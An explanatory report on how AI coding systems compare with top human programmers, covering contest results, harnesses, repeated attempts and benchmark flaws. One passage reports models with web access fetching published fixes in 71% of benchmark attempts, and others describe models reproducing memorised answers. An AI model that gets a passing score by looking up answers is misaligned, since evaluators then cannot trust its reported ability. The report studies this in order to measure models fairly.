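# Has AI reached the level of the best human programmers? The evidence from contests, tests, working software and hacking

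## What it means for an AI to match the best programmers

Large language models, AI systems that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then produce text, now program well enough that people compare them with the strongest human programmers. In July 2026 a system from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, finished ahead of every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a leading programming contest in Japan. It is harder to say whether such a result puts AI level with the best programmers in general, because programmers do several quite different jobs, and a test of one may reveal little about the rest.

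### The kinds of work and the people who do them best

In a programming contest, the problem statement specifies what the program will receive, what it must return and how fast it must run, and the solution is often a page of code that nobody will need again. Repairing a fault in existing software is different because the programmer starts from a complaint, has to find the cause in files that other people wrote, and must change the code without breaking what already works. Those who build and maintain a large system live with their choices for years and spend much of their effort keeping the code understandable to colleagues. Somebody also has to decide what to build, and what to give up when speed, cost and safety conflict.

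Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, sort programming tasks by how much of the code a change touches, how hard the reasoning is, and how much a human steers. A difficult contest problem requires very hard reasoning about a small amount of code, while moving an old program to a new version of its language can require fairly simple changes across a large amount of code. One of their examples, a migration between two versions of the language Scala, took a year because libraries were no longer compatible and features that the old code relied on had disappeared. Even in the heavily automated future they hope for, people still decide what to build and which trade-offs to accept.

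Closed puzzles are the only part of this work with a precise ranking of programmers. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for example, drew 60,948 students into its regional rounds for 2026, and teams from up to 140 universities can reach the final. Each team of three gets one computer and five hours. The judges run every submission against tests that contestants cannot see beforehand. The team that solves the most problems wins, and ties go to the team with the lowest total time. For each solved problem, that total includes the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for every earlier rejected one.

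Codeforces, a large contest website, rates contestants and problems on a single Elo-type scale, like the one used in chess. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating as their own. In the usual Elo formula, the chance is 1/(1 + 10^((D − R)/400)), where R is the contestant's rating and D is the problem's. A contestant rated 400 points above a problem therefore has about a 91% chance of solving it. More than 99.9% of participants fail to solve problems rated above 3,000. AtCoder also rates its contestants, and its *Heuristic Finalists* lists one 2026 finalist with a rating of 3281, second in the ranking.

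These tables rank only the people who enter. ICPC excludes anyone who has already competed in two finals, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for secondary-school pupils, so "the top human score" there is the best pupil's score that year. The AtCoder finals come closer to bringing together the world's best programmers. *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (Understanding AI, 2026) describes their two divisions. The algorithm division sets problems with exact answers, while contestants in the heuristic division try to get the highest score they can on one open-ended problem.

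No such table exists for senior maintainers, who decide which changes enter a large software project, or for domain experts, who know the banking rules or the physics that a program has to get right. Two maintainers rarely repair the same fault in the same project under the same conditions, and hidden tests can't measure whether a design will save trouble five years later. These engineers have reputations among colleagues instead of ratings. A claim that AI has passed the best engineers therefore depends on someone's opinion of who those engineers are.

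### Three comparisons that people confuse

Contests compare an AI working alone with the best human programmers. Much other research compares it with a typical professional, for example by timing how long skilled people need for a task and then checking whether a model can do the task at all. A system can meet that standard and still be far below the best programmers.

Comparing humans who have AI with humans who don't is a different test, because it measures how useful the tool is. An assistant that would fail at the whole job can still save a good engineer an hour a day, and a much stronger one can save no time if the engineer spends that hour checking its work.

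Human baselines, the measured results of people doing the same task, often include help from AI. For *AppSci-Bench*, a test of building AI agents for business tasks, two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reports that the automated system, which also ran on Opus 4.8, trailed the stronger of the two human attempts on most tasks. That gap is an estimate, from very few people, of what a person adds to the model, not of how the model compares with an unaided programmer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) similarly cautions that access to AI tools may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench, a set of tasks for which people had eight hours each.

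### What a fair comparison must fix

Even the right pair of competitors can meet on unequal terms. Whoever sets up the comparison has to settle six things.

- The task: both sides need the same problem, new to both, with a clear standard of success. Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Its warning example is a task that called for a script without naming a location for the file, while the tests assumed a particular one.
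- The time: equal hours on the clock can hide very unequal resources. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) recommends counting workers, software licences, processor time, human attention and tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes).
- The tools, and internet access above all. When Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, let models repair known faults in public software with the web switched on, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix. They threw those runs away and cut the connection.
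- The number of attempts: ICPC charges 20 minutes for a rejected submission to a problem that the team later solves. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* set no penalty but require a wait of five minutes between submissions, without which a machine could submit far more often than a person.
- The cost: Sakana AI, for instance, reported that its system beat 804 people in an AtCoder contest on $1,300 of computing. Without a figure of this kind nobody can tell whether hiring a person would have been cheaper.
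- The judge: hidden tests are quick and impartial, but they cover only what their writers foresaw. Experienced engineers can also weigh readability and design, though slowly, and they may disagree.

Few studies control all six. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports a system that outscored the best human at IOI 2026 under the contestants' own limits on time, internet access and submissions. This is a strong design, although it does not equalise computing power. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026), an AI solver scored below the average contestant on all but one of the IOI tasks compared. The paper acknowledges that the solver and the contestants worked under substantially different conditions, so the solver's low scores are poor evidence of how they would rank in a real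 contest.

### Agents, harnesses and test-time compute

A language model on its own only takes in text and returns text. To repair software, it needs a way to open files, run programs and get the results. The software that provides this is called the harness, in the broad sense that Hugging Face describes in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026); some writers call it a scaffold. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request, such as to run the project's tests. The harness runs them and adds the output to the model's next input, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit. The model and harness together make an agent, and Anthropic notes that an agent's score measures both.

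Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's score depends on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the SWE-bench Pro software tasks under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code. Liu and Han object that almost all such gaps come from single runs, and that an agent's score moves by several points when it repeats the same test. They ran seven models through three widely used harnesses on real fault reports from Python projects, then repeated runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating a run with the same harness. But one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

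*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reaches a similar result with three models on 642 tasks. The harness accounts for 0.3% of the variation in outcomes and the model for 2.7%. But Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness could cost three to four times as much as the cheapest for the same model and tasks. Their study is the better evidence of the two because they repeated their runs. A lead of two or three points for one agent over another is not convincing until someone has run both again.

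The harnesses in that study give the model one attempt at each task. Other harnesses mainly let a model use more test-time compute, the computing done while working on a problem rather than during training. This compute can go into longer reasoning, many parallel attempts, or rounds of testing and correction, and the gains can be large. Ginsburg reports that one small model scored 291 points on the IOI 2025 problems after specialised training, and 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3, once a harness generated, evaluated and refined many varied solutions. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) that OpenAI's winning system also consisted of a model and a small harness for scaling up test-time compute.

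### What repeated attempts can and cannot buy

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. The chance that it fails five tries in a row is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one of the five succeeds, usually called pass@5, is about 92%. The chance that all five succeed, which Anthropic writes as pass^5, is 0.4^5, or about 1%.

Independence between tries is a strong assumption. If 40% is an average over many problems, and the agent always solves the same 40% of them and never solves the rest, then it solves no more problems with five tries at each than with one.

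The 92% is also of little use without a way to identify which try succeeded. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small model tried each of a set of mathematics problems many times. Between 100 and 10,000 tries per problem, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When the researchers had to choose one answer, by majority vote or with a learned scoring model, the biggest improvement was from 40.50% to 41.41%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that a vote returns the most common answer, so if that answer is wrong, more tries only reinforce it.

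Programmers can pick out a correct try more easily than most people, because they can run code against tests. But tests let some wrong programs through, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this limits what retries can achieve. If the tests accept every correct program and one wrong program in ten, then 40% of the 40% agent's tries are correct and pass, while 6% are wrong and pass. A program that passes is therefore correct with probability 0.40/0.46, or 87%. Submitting the first of five tries that passes yields a correct program 83% of the time, and more tries cannot raise that above 87%. In general, the ceiling is p/(p + (1 − p)f), where p is the success rate per try and f is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. For an agent that succeeds on 5% of tries, the same tests give a ceiling of 34%.

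Stroebl and colleagues also penalized undetected bugs in their experiments on short Python problems. With that penalty, the best number of tries was often below ten, even if computing was free. Newer models have overtaken the ones they used, but the same calculation applies to any model.

When an AI submits several solutions in a contest, the organisers' judging system identifies which ones pass. In ordinary software work, an engineer may have to read five candidate repairs to find one that works, and a pass@5 score doesn't include the hours this takes.

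### Writing code and breaking it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, such as a missing check that lets anyone log in with an empty password. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses the flaw. Finding a vulnerability takes many of the skills of a good programmer, above all reading unfamiliar code and working out what it will do. But a programmer building software has to make it work and leave no vulnerabilities, whereas an attacker needs only one and looks for it in inputs that nobody planned for. An attacker can also usually see at once whether an exploit works, so repeated attempts are unusually effective.

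A study of human programmers gives mixed evidence on whether skill at writing programs goes with skill at security. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) ran three contests with 156 teams, who wrote programs to a specification, such as a simulated bank and cash machine, and then attacked one another's work. Teams that had also built a qualifying program found more security bugs than teams that had not. This suggests a shared skill, although the builders had also spent about two weeks working with the specification, and that familiarity may explain part of their lead. Programs in C and C++ scored higher at first, largely because they worked well and fast, but they were 11 times as likely to have a reported security flaw as programs in languages with stricter built-in checks. Parker and colleagues warn against assuming that good breakers will be good builders,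 or that top coders can produce secure systems.

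## Live contests between AI systems and champion programmers

Live contests are the most direct evidence of how AI compares with the best human programmers, at least on short, precisely stated problems, because the problems are new to everyone and the human competitors are trying to win. In 2024 OpenAI's entry finished mid-field at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school pupils. By 2026 AI systems had outscored the best humans in contests for pupils, university students and the world's top competitors of any age.

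### How the contests score a solution

Problems in an algorithm contest have exact answers. Some of the hidden tests use very large inputs, and a correct program fails them if it runs too slowly. Most of the difficulty is in finding a method whose running time grows slowly as the input gets larger.

IOI contestants work alone, with five hours to solve three problems on each of two days. Each problem is worth 100 points, so the maximum is 600. The points are divided among subtasks, which restrict the input in different ways, such as keeping it small or giving it a convenient structure. Under the 2026 rules, as Ginsburg describes them, a contestant can submit up to 50 programs for each problem, at most one a minute. The score for the problem is the sum of the best results on each subtask across all those submissions. If one program earns 10 and 25 points on two subtasks, and a later one fails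 both but earns 40 on a third, the contestant gets 75 points. About a twelfth of the contestants receive gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze.

ICPC gives no partial credit, so a single program has to pass every hidden test for a problem. Ties are broken on penalty time, which mattered a great deal in 2025. The Codeforces user chenjb pointed out that the team in fourth place, the last to win gold, had solved as many problems as the team in seventeenth, which won no medal.

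In a heuristic contest nobody can compute the best possible answer, so contestants compete to find the best one they can. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes an AtCoder problem in which contestants choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan the shortest route they can. There are roughly 10^200 combinations, too many to check. A contestant might start with a greedy method, which builds a plan by always taking the step that looks best at that moment, and then improve the plan by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. Early on, simulated annealing also keeps some changes that make the plan worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck. These contests last from four hours to two weeks, and there is usually still room to improve the answer at the end.

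### 2024 and 2025: from mid-table to first place

OpenAI's system narrowly missed a bronze medal at IOI 2024, placing at the 49th percentile, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had built it for the contest, focusing its training on code and designing by hand the procedure for producing and choosing answers. After the contest, OpenAI's more general model o3 passed the gold threshold on the same problems within the official submission limit. At IOI 2025, an OpenAI system outscored all but five of the 330 contestants.

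The field was stronger at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2025, where OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division. The model worked for ten hours without human help against twelve finalists. It led for much of that time, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, overtook it and won narrowly. The model finished ahead of the other eleven. OpenAI did not have a system good enough for the algorithm division that year, as Understanding AI notes, so the top human algorithm specialists still had no serious machine opponent in mid-2025.

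In September 2025 OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems in an official AI track at the ICPC finals in Baku. According to a company statement in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*, the system had the same PDF of problems and the same five hours as the students, and the same judge handled both sets of submissions at the same time. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model decided which to submit. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, said that the first answer was correct on 11 problems and that the hardest problem took nine submissions.

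According to the final scoreboard of ICPC (2025), the best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems in 21 submissions and submitted nothing for the twelfth, Problem C. The second and third teams, from the University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University, solved ten each. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also solved ten, and The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) adds that Problem C was among them. Even if Gemini had the worst penalty time of the three, it would have placed fourth among the 139 human teams, which was enough for gold.

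An AI system first won a public heuristic contest outright in December 2025. Contestants in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 had four hours to write a program that plans production in a small economy, where machines make apples, other machines make those machines, and so on. The program had to decide which machines to upgrade and in what order. Sakana AI, a Tokyo research company, entered ALE-Agent, a harness that calls several models in parallel, compares the programs they write, summarises what worked and uses the summary in the next round. The agent made its first submission after two hours and immediately took first place in the provisional table. It traded the lead with a human contestant, yosupo, before pulling ahead for good half an hour later, and finished above 804 people.

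Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to find it hard. The solution he had in mind quickly surveys many overall plans and then refines the most promising. ALE-Agent's program instead made small changes to one plan and occasionally rebuilt a large part of it, which let it escape from plans that small changes could not improve. Nochide had not foreseen that method and was impressed by it. But after reading the agent's logs, he concluded that people had still done better at constructing the initial greedy plan, which requires experimenting to learn how the problem behaves. He thought the agent's advantage came from the enormous number of variations it could try.

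### 2026: wins over the world's best

OpenAI returned to the AtCoder finals in July 2026 and entered both divisions. The heuristic final took two days, and the organisers chose a problem they hoped would suit humans, but OpenAI's system won easily. Heuristic scores don't translate easily into a measure of skill, so Understanding AI asked Psyho how far behind the humans were. Psyho said this was hard to predict but guessed that they would have needed at least a few more days of work to catch up.

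The algorithm final was held the next day, and the twelve human finalists had seven hours to solve five problems. Psyho described two of the problems, D and E, as unusually hard even by AtCoder's standards. After two hours, no human had solved more than one problem, and OpenAI's system had failed several times on both D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later, finishing with all five problems solved and 8,300 points. The runner-up had 4,300 points, and no human solved C or E. A prize of 600,000 yen was available to any finalist who both won and beat the AI.

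The system made slow progress on D and E. A year or two earlier, a model would usually either find a solution quickly or never find one, and Psyho remarked that the system had moved beyond that. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that the team had not seen AtCoder problems this hard before. On past contests, the system usually finished everything within an hour. He also said that six months earlier it would have failed on most of these five problems.

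The IOI took place in Tashkent in August 2026, with nearly 400 contestants. Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The threshold for gold was 361.12. A system built by the chip company NVIDIA scored 535.4 on the same problems during the contest, before they became public. NVIDIA's team ran the system itself, without IOI supervision. The system was not an official entrant, and its score is not in the official ranking.

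NVIDIA's team then ran a more general version of the system five more times on the same problems. Those runs averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one would have left Xu in first place. NVIDIA's lead was narrower than OpenAI's at AtCoder, and it was over pupils rather than the strongest adults. But Ginsburg explains NVIDIA's system in far more detail than OpenAI has explained its own.

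ICPC scheduled its 2026 finals in Dubai for 15 to 20 November. No AI score from those finals appears to be public, so the Baku results remain the latest comparison with the best university teams.

### How NVIDIA's system used its fifty submissions

The method behind the IOI 2026 score is called GenCorrect. For each problem it goes through the following steps, five times over.

1. The model writes up to 200 programs in parallel, and the harness checks that they compile. In the first round the model has only the problem statement to go on.
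2. The harness chooses ten programs that differ from one another. It begins with one well-formed program and keeps adding the candidate that is least similar to those it has already chosen. In symbols, it picks the program c that maximises the minimum, over all z in C, of 1 − sim(c, z), where C is the set chosen so far and sim measures how many short runs of code two programs share. It then groups every other candidate with the most similar of the ten, and takes one program from each group by crude signs of completeness, such as its length and whether it contains the usual parts.
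3. It submits these ten, and the judging system returns a score for every subtask.
4. The harness records the best score so far on each subtask. The prompt for the next round contains those scores and several earlier programs, and instructs the model to pick one unfinished subtask and concentrate on that.

NVIDIA tested two models on the IOI 2025 problems in five rounds of ten submissions, using all 50 that the IOI allows. The larger model averaged 343.9 points after the first round, passed the gold threshold in the third, and averaged 502.0 after the fifth. The much smaller model started slightly higher, at 360.6, but gained only 108 points by the end.

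Another of Ginsburg's measurements helps explain why the later rounds add so much. The larger model would score 505 points if it could submit 200 independently written programs per problem and count its best result on each subtask. Ten programs chosen from a batch of 200 earned only 343.9. A typical batch therefore already contained programs that would earn most of the points, but the harness couldn't identify them. Feedback from the judge closed almost all of the gap with a quarter as many submissions as the full batch.

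ICPC's judge is much less helpful because it only accepts or rejects submissions. On the ICPC 2025 problems, the larger model's average rose from 9.0 problems solved in the first round to 9.6 in the second, then stopped improving.

For the live run in 2026, the team enlarged the last of the five rounds to 1,000 programs per problem, which allowed 1,800 programs per problem in total. To choose ten of the 1,000, the model wrote 50 small programs that generate test inputs. The harness kept 100 valid inputs, ran every candidate on them, and ranked the candidates with a scoring script that the model had also written. The team also compressed the model to run 3.7 times as fast, accepting weaker individual answers in return for many more of them. With one program per problem, the compressed version earned 52.8% of the IOI 2025 points, compared with 59.4% for the original.

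### What one attempt achieves, and what an average contest looks like

A model that gets a single try does much worse. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Saad Alarifi and Mohammed Alam gave GPT-5.5 three past IOI problems at medium reasoning effort. They ran each problem 81 times, using nine differently worded prompts, and each run produced one program without feedback. Human contestants had averaged between 36 and 39 points on each problem. GPT-5.5 averaged 67 on the 2022 problem, about 31 on the 2024 problem and 25 on the 2025 problem. Gold medallists averaged about 77 on the 2022 problem and more than twice GPT-5.5's score on the other two.

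The number of attempts explains most of the apparent conflict between these numbers and the victories at AtCoder and the IOI. NVIDIA's larger model averaged 304 points, far below gold, on IOI 2025 with one program per problem, and 502 with GenCorrect. The humans in Alarifi and Alam's comparison could submit 50 times and see their subtask scores after each submission. Their study is good evidence of what someone gets by pasting a hard contest problem into a chat window once.

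Contamination may also have contributed to the decline from 2022 to 2025 by raising the 2022 score. All three problems are older than GPT-5.5's training data, and solutions to the oldest have had the most time to spread across the internet. Three problems are too few to separate this effect from ordinary differences in difficulty. Live contests avoid this concern because their problems have not been published when the system starts work.

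A single contest also has only a handful of problems, which makes it a small sample. For *LiveOIBench*, Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 403 problems from 72 contests in 14 informatics olympiads held between 2023 and 2025, together with the contestants' results. They tested 34 models. GPT-5 did best, at the 82nd percentile of human contestants on average, while the best model with downloadable weights reached the 60th. They found very few signs of contamination.

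GPT-5 beat about four in five contestants but not the top medallists. Yet in Baku, as part of OpenAI's system, the same model solved 11 of 12 problems, as many as the best human team. Because the contests and scoring differ, nobody can say exactly how much of the gap comes from the additional computing and the second model that chose the submissions. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat a company's contest result as typical of the model its customers can use. According to the plain-language summary of *LiveOIBench*, models had most trouble with problems that need a clever new plan, particularly one that breaks the task into many connected subproblems. GPT-5 is more than a year old and newer models have overtaken it, so its 82nd-percentile result describes 2025. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with current models to know whether the weakness remains.

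Sakana AI published its agent's full contest record, which is more modest than the agent's December win in Contest 058 suggests. That win was its first. In spring 2025 an earlier version of ALE-Agent came 154th in one AtCoder heuristic contest and 21st in the next. Its rating over all its contests was 2592, which would rank it 66th among active human competitors. That is excellent by ordinary standards, but well short of the world's best.

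OpenAI's wins in July 2026 are harder to attribute to luck. It won by wide margins in two different formats within the same week, and Minaiev's account of the practice runs suggests that the system was also strong on earlier contests.

### Did the machines have an unfair advantage?

**Computing power.** NVIDIA's live run used up to 760 GB300 processors, which are among the most powerful data-centre chips, while an IOI contestant has one computer. ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in four hours, about 20 a minute. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises the program a dozen times at most in a contest of that length. Ginsburg acknowledges that the resources were unequal and describes the IOI result as a comparison of systems under the same time and submission limits.

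This objection is irrelevant to whether a machine can solve the hardest contest problems as quickly as the best people can, just as hardware was irrelevant when computers overtook chess champions. Cost does matter when deciding whether to give a machine the job. Sakana AI's four-hour run cost $1,300, but no comparable figure seems to be public for OpenAI's wins. The objection is strongest against the idea that models have better judgement than top contestants. Nochide's reading of the logs and NVIDIA's decision to trade the quality of each answer for quantity both suggest that in some of these results volume made up for weaker individual attempts. The objection applies less well to the Baku result, because OpenAI's system needed only one submission for 11 of the 12 problems there, although it may have generated many candidates before choosing.

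**Penalties for wrong submissions.** The IOI's rules suit a system like GenCorrect very well because a failed submission carries no penalty and points from different programs add up. Under ICPC rules, nine rejected programs before an accepted one add 180 minutes to a team's total. The winning team from St. Petersburg received only 200 minutes of such penalties in the whole contest. Ginsburg compares the roughly nine ICPC problems NVIDIA's models solved with the result of the fourth-placed team, which won gold. But a team could also solve nine problems and finish seventeenth, without a medal, and a system that submits ten programs at a time would probably have ranked near the bottom of the teams that solved nine.

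OpenAI's ICPC score doesn't have this weakness. Its eight rejected submissions added 160 minutes of penalty time, but a team with 12 solved problems ranks ahead of one with 11 regardless of penalties. In the AtCoder algorithm final, too, the system solved two problems that no human solved.

**Special training.** NVIDIA's team trained its models on solutions to contest problems, drawn from a collection of 22,000, and used the IOI 2025 problems to tune the system for 2026. Training raised the small model's score on IOI 2025 from 130 to 291 points, with one program per problem. The larger model started out better and gained only about 30 points from lighter training. OpenAI says it did not train its ICPC models for that contest. Minaiev described the model in the 2026 AtCoder system as comparable to GPT-5.6, which went on general sale the same week.

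Training on old contest problems is hardly unfair, since human champions have also practised on them for years, but it limits what one can conclude about other work. A win by a model trained heavily for contests is evidence about contests, and Ginsburg warns that the findings may not carry over to anything else. A win by a general model is somewhat better evidence of broad ability, although general models have certainly seen many contest problems too.

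AI companies sponsor some of these contests. OpenAI sponsored the 2026 AtCoder event, and Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* lists both OpenAI and Google among ICPC's long-term sponsors. IOI's *IC 2025 Jul minutes* (2025) record a committee member explaining that the idea of AI companies competing on site had come up in talks about sponsorship. None of this suggests that anyone tampered with a result. The ICPC's own judge marked OpenAI's programs, and the AtCoder finals took place in front of an audience. Selective reporting is more likely, because a company can choose which contests to enter and has little reason to advertise a poor showing. That is another reason to value Sakana AI's complete record and to give the unsupervised IOI run slightly less weight than the AtCoder wins.

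### How far contest problems resemble software work

Even a fair contest tests a narrow skill. Psyho describes the problems in AtCoder's algorithm finals as very heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement, roughly the reverse of a large code migration. Contest problems also come with a judge that is always right and responds within minutes, which GenCorrect used to gain 158 points on IOI 2025. A programmer adding a feature to a company's billing system has only the team's own tests and later complaints to go by.

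Heuristic contests come somewhat closer to real work. AtCoder bases many of them on industrial problems such as delivery routes and production schedules, and some contestants solve such problems for a living. The problems have no perfect answer, and contestants have to decide which improvements to spend their remaining time on. Sakana AI's agent had difficulty with this in 2025. It sometimes failed to fix its own bugs, repeatedly exceeded the time limit because it misjudged how slow its code was, and kept refining parts of the program that hardly affected the score. It did well in four-hour contests but poorly in two-week ones, which suggests that its speed advantage faded when people had time to think and experiment.

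OpenAI's win in the two-day heuristic final in 2026 weakens that last point, because the humans had more time and the problem was supposed to favour them. But nobody has yet shown the same result over two weeks.

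## Benchmarks that score code by running tests

When programmers fix a fault in a well-run software project, they usually add tests that would catch it if it came back. Researchers have used those tests to build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. They give an AI model the same fault to fix and run the tests on its code. AI companies now routinely cite the resulting percentages when they announce new models. Since 2023 the best score on the original type of task has risen from about 2% to above 95%, partly because of flaws in the tests.

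### How a fault becomes a test item

Jimenez and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report faults there in written notes called issues, and programmers can propose repairs as pull requests, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. *SWE-bench* contains 2,294 issues with matching pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains that Jimenez and colleagues kept only accepted changes that came with tests, and ran those tests to confirm that they failed before the repair and passed after it.

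One item comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue was that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Its rule for valid names, the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols, but in Python the closing `$` also matches just before a final line break.

1. The model receives the text of the issue and Django's code as it stood before the repair. It doesn't see the human repair or the tests.
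2. The model finds the faulty code and returns a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add. The human patch replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text. It did so twice, because Django has one rule for English letters and another for other alphabets.
3. The harness applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and must now pass. For this fault, such a test offers a name with a line break at the end and expects Django to refuse it. The "pass-to-pass" tests check that everything else, such as accepting ordinary names, still works.
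4. The item counts as solved if every test passes. There is no partial credit, so a patch that corrected one rule and missed the other would earn nothing if the tests covered both.

A model's score is the percentage of items it solves. Claude 2, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried in 2023, solved 1.96%.

### SWE-bench Verified, from hard to nearly solved

Some of the original items were unfair to the models. The description might leave out something that the tests required, or a test might fail because of the computer it ran on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had software engineers review 1,699 items in 2024, with three people checking each. The company kept 500 of them, which became SWE-bench Verified.

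Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% on it in November 2025 (Kanchwala, 2025, *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*). By June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer restrictions.

OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified scores in February, before those results. Progress had slowed to six points in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the test items. It audited 138 items that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each item, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the items.

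In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The human programmer's fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name. The issue never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, a pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults, but the model receives the description of only one. Another 5.1% had other problems.

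OpenAI chose these items because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty items, or 16% of the 500, and the items nobody audited may include more. The later scores look odd because OpenAI considered the 82 extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable person or model, yet a model that scores 95.5% fails only about 22 items in total, so it must solve around 60 of the 82. Perhaps the auditors were too pessimistic, or newer models are good at guessing what a project's programmers would have done. The models may also have seen the answers.

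### Evidence that models had seen the answers

Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data, is hard to avoid when both are public. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company had rated as almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't mentioned in the issue. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

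OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models from different companies on every item, over 15 rounds of conversation. GPT-5 had the answers and could vary its approach, while another model checked that its prompts didn't reveal too much. All three models reproduced some of the material. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identification number of the Django username item and produced the old pattern, the new pattern and the exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a comment from another project's code.

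This is convincing evidence of exposure, but it doesn't show how much exposure raised the scores. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but it didn't calculate a corrected score. A model could also have learned the username repair without reading the benchmark, because every later version of Django contains it. A good programmer could work out that repair in minutes, so a model that remembered it might have been able to solve the problem anyway.

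*SWE-rebench V2* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 solved 36% of 60 newly collected Python tasks (95% confidence interval 24% to 48%), compared with 80.9% on Verified. The whole difference can't be attributed to memorization, because the new tasks may be harder, and a collection assembled at large scale may contain more faulty items than one that engineers screened by hand. Still, the gap is large enough that nobody should read the Verified score as the chance that a model will fix an arbitrary bug.

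### What the successors changed

SWE-bench Pro keeps the two groups of tests but takes its code from different sources. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes tasks from private company code and from public projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. The designers expected AI companies to avoid training on such code. They also had people write a list of requirements for each task, including function names where necessary, to prevent failures like the one in pylint.

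The best models solved about 23% of the public tasks at launch. Eight months later the top score was 80.3%. OpenAI had recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified, and it now audited Pro as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of those tasks broken, while panels of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

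The second audit also found tests that were too lenient. This was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, where an incomplete repair could pass because the tests barely checked the requested feature. Unlike overly strict tests, lenient ones can push a score above the share of sound tasks. OpenAI, which sells its own models, conducted both audits, but it published examples that anyone can check, and the February evidence included its own model's leaks.

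Terminal-Bench covers more kinds of work. An agent controls a computer by typing commands in a terminal, and tests check the result. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced version 2.0, which has 89 tasks, each with a human-written solution. The best agents scored below 65%. The Terminal-Bench (2026) team later corrected 28 of those tasks, and the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose by 12.1% without any change to the model. By July 2026 two models had reached 89% on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

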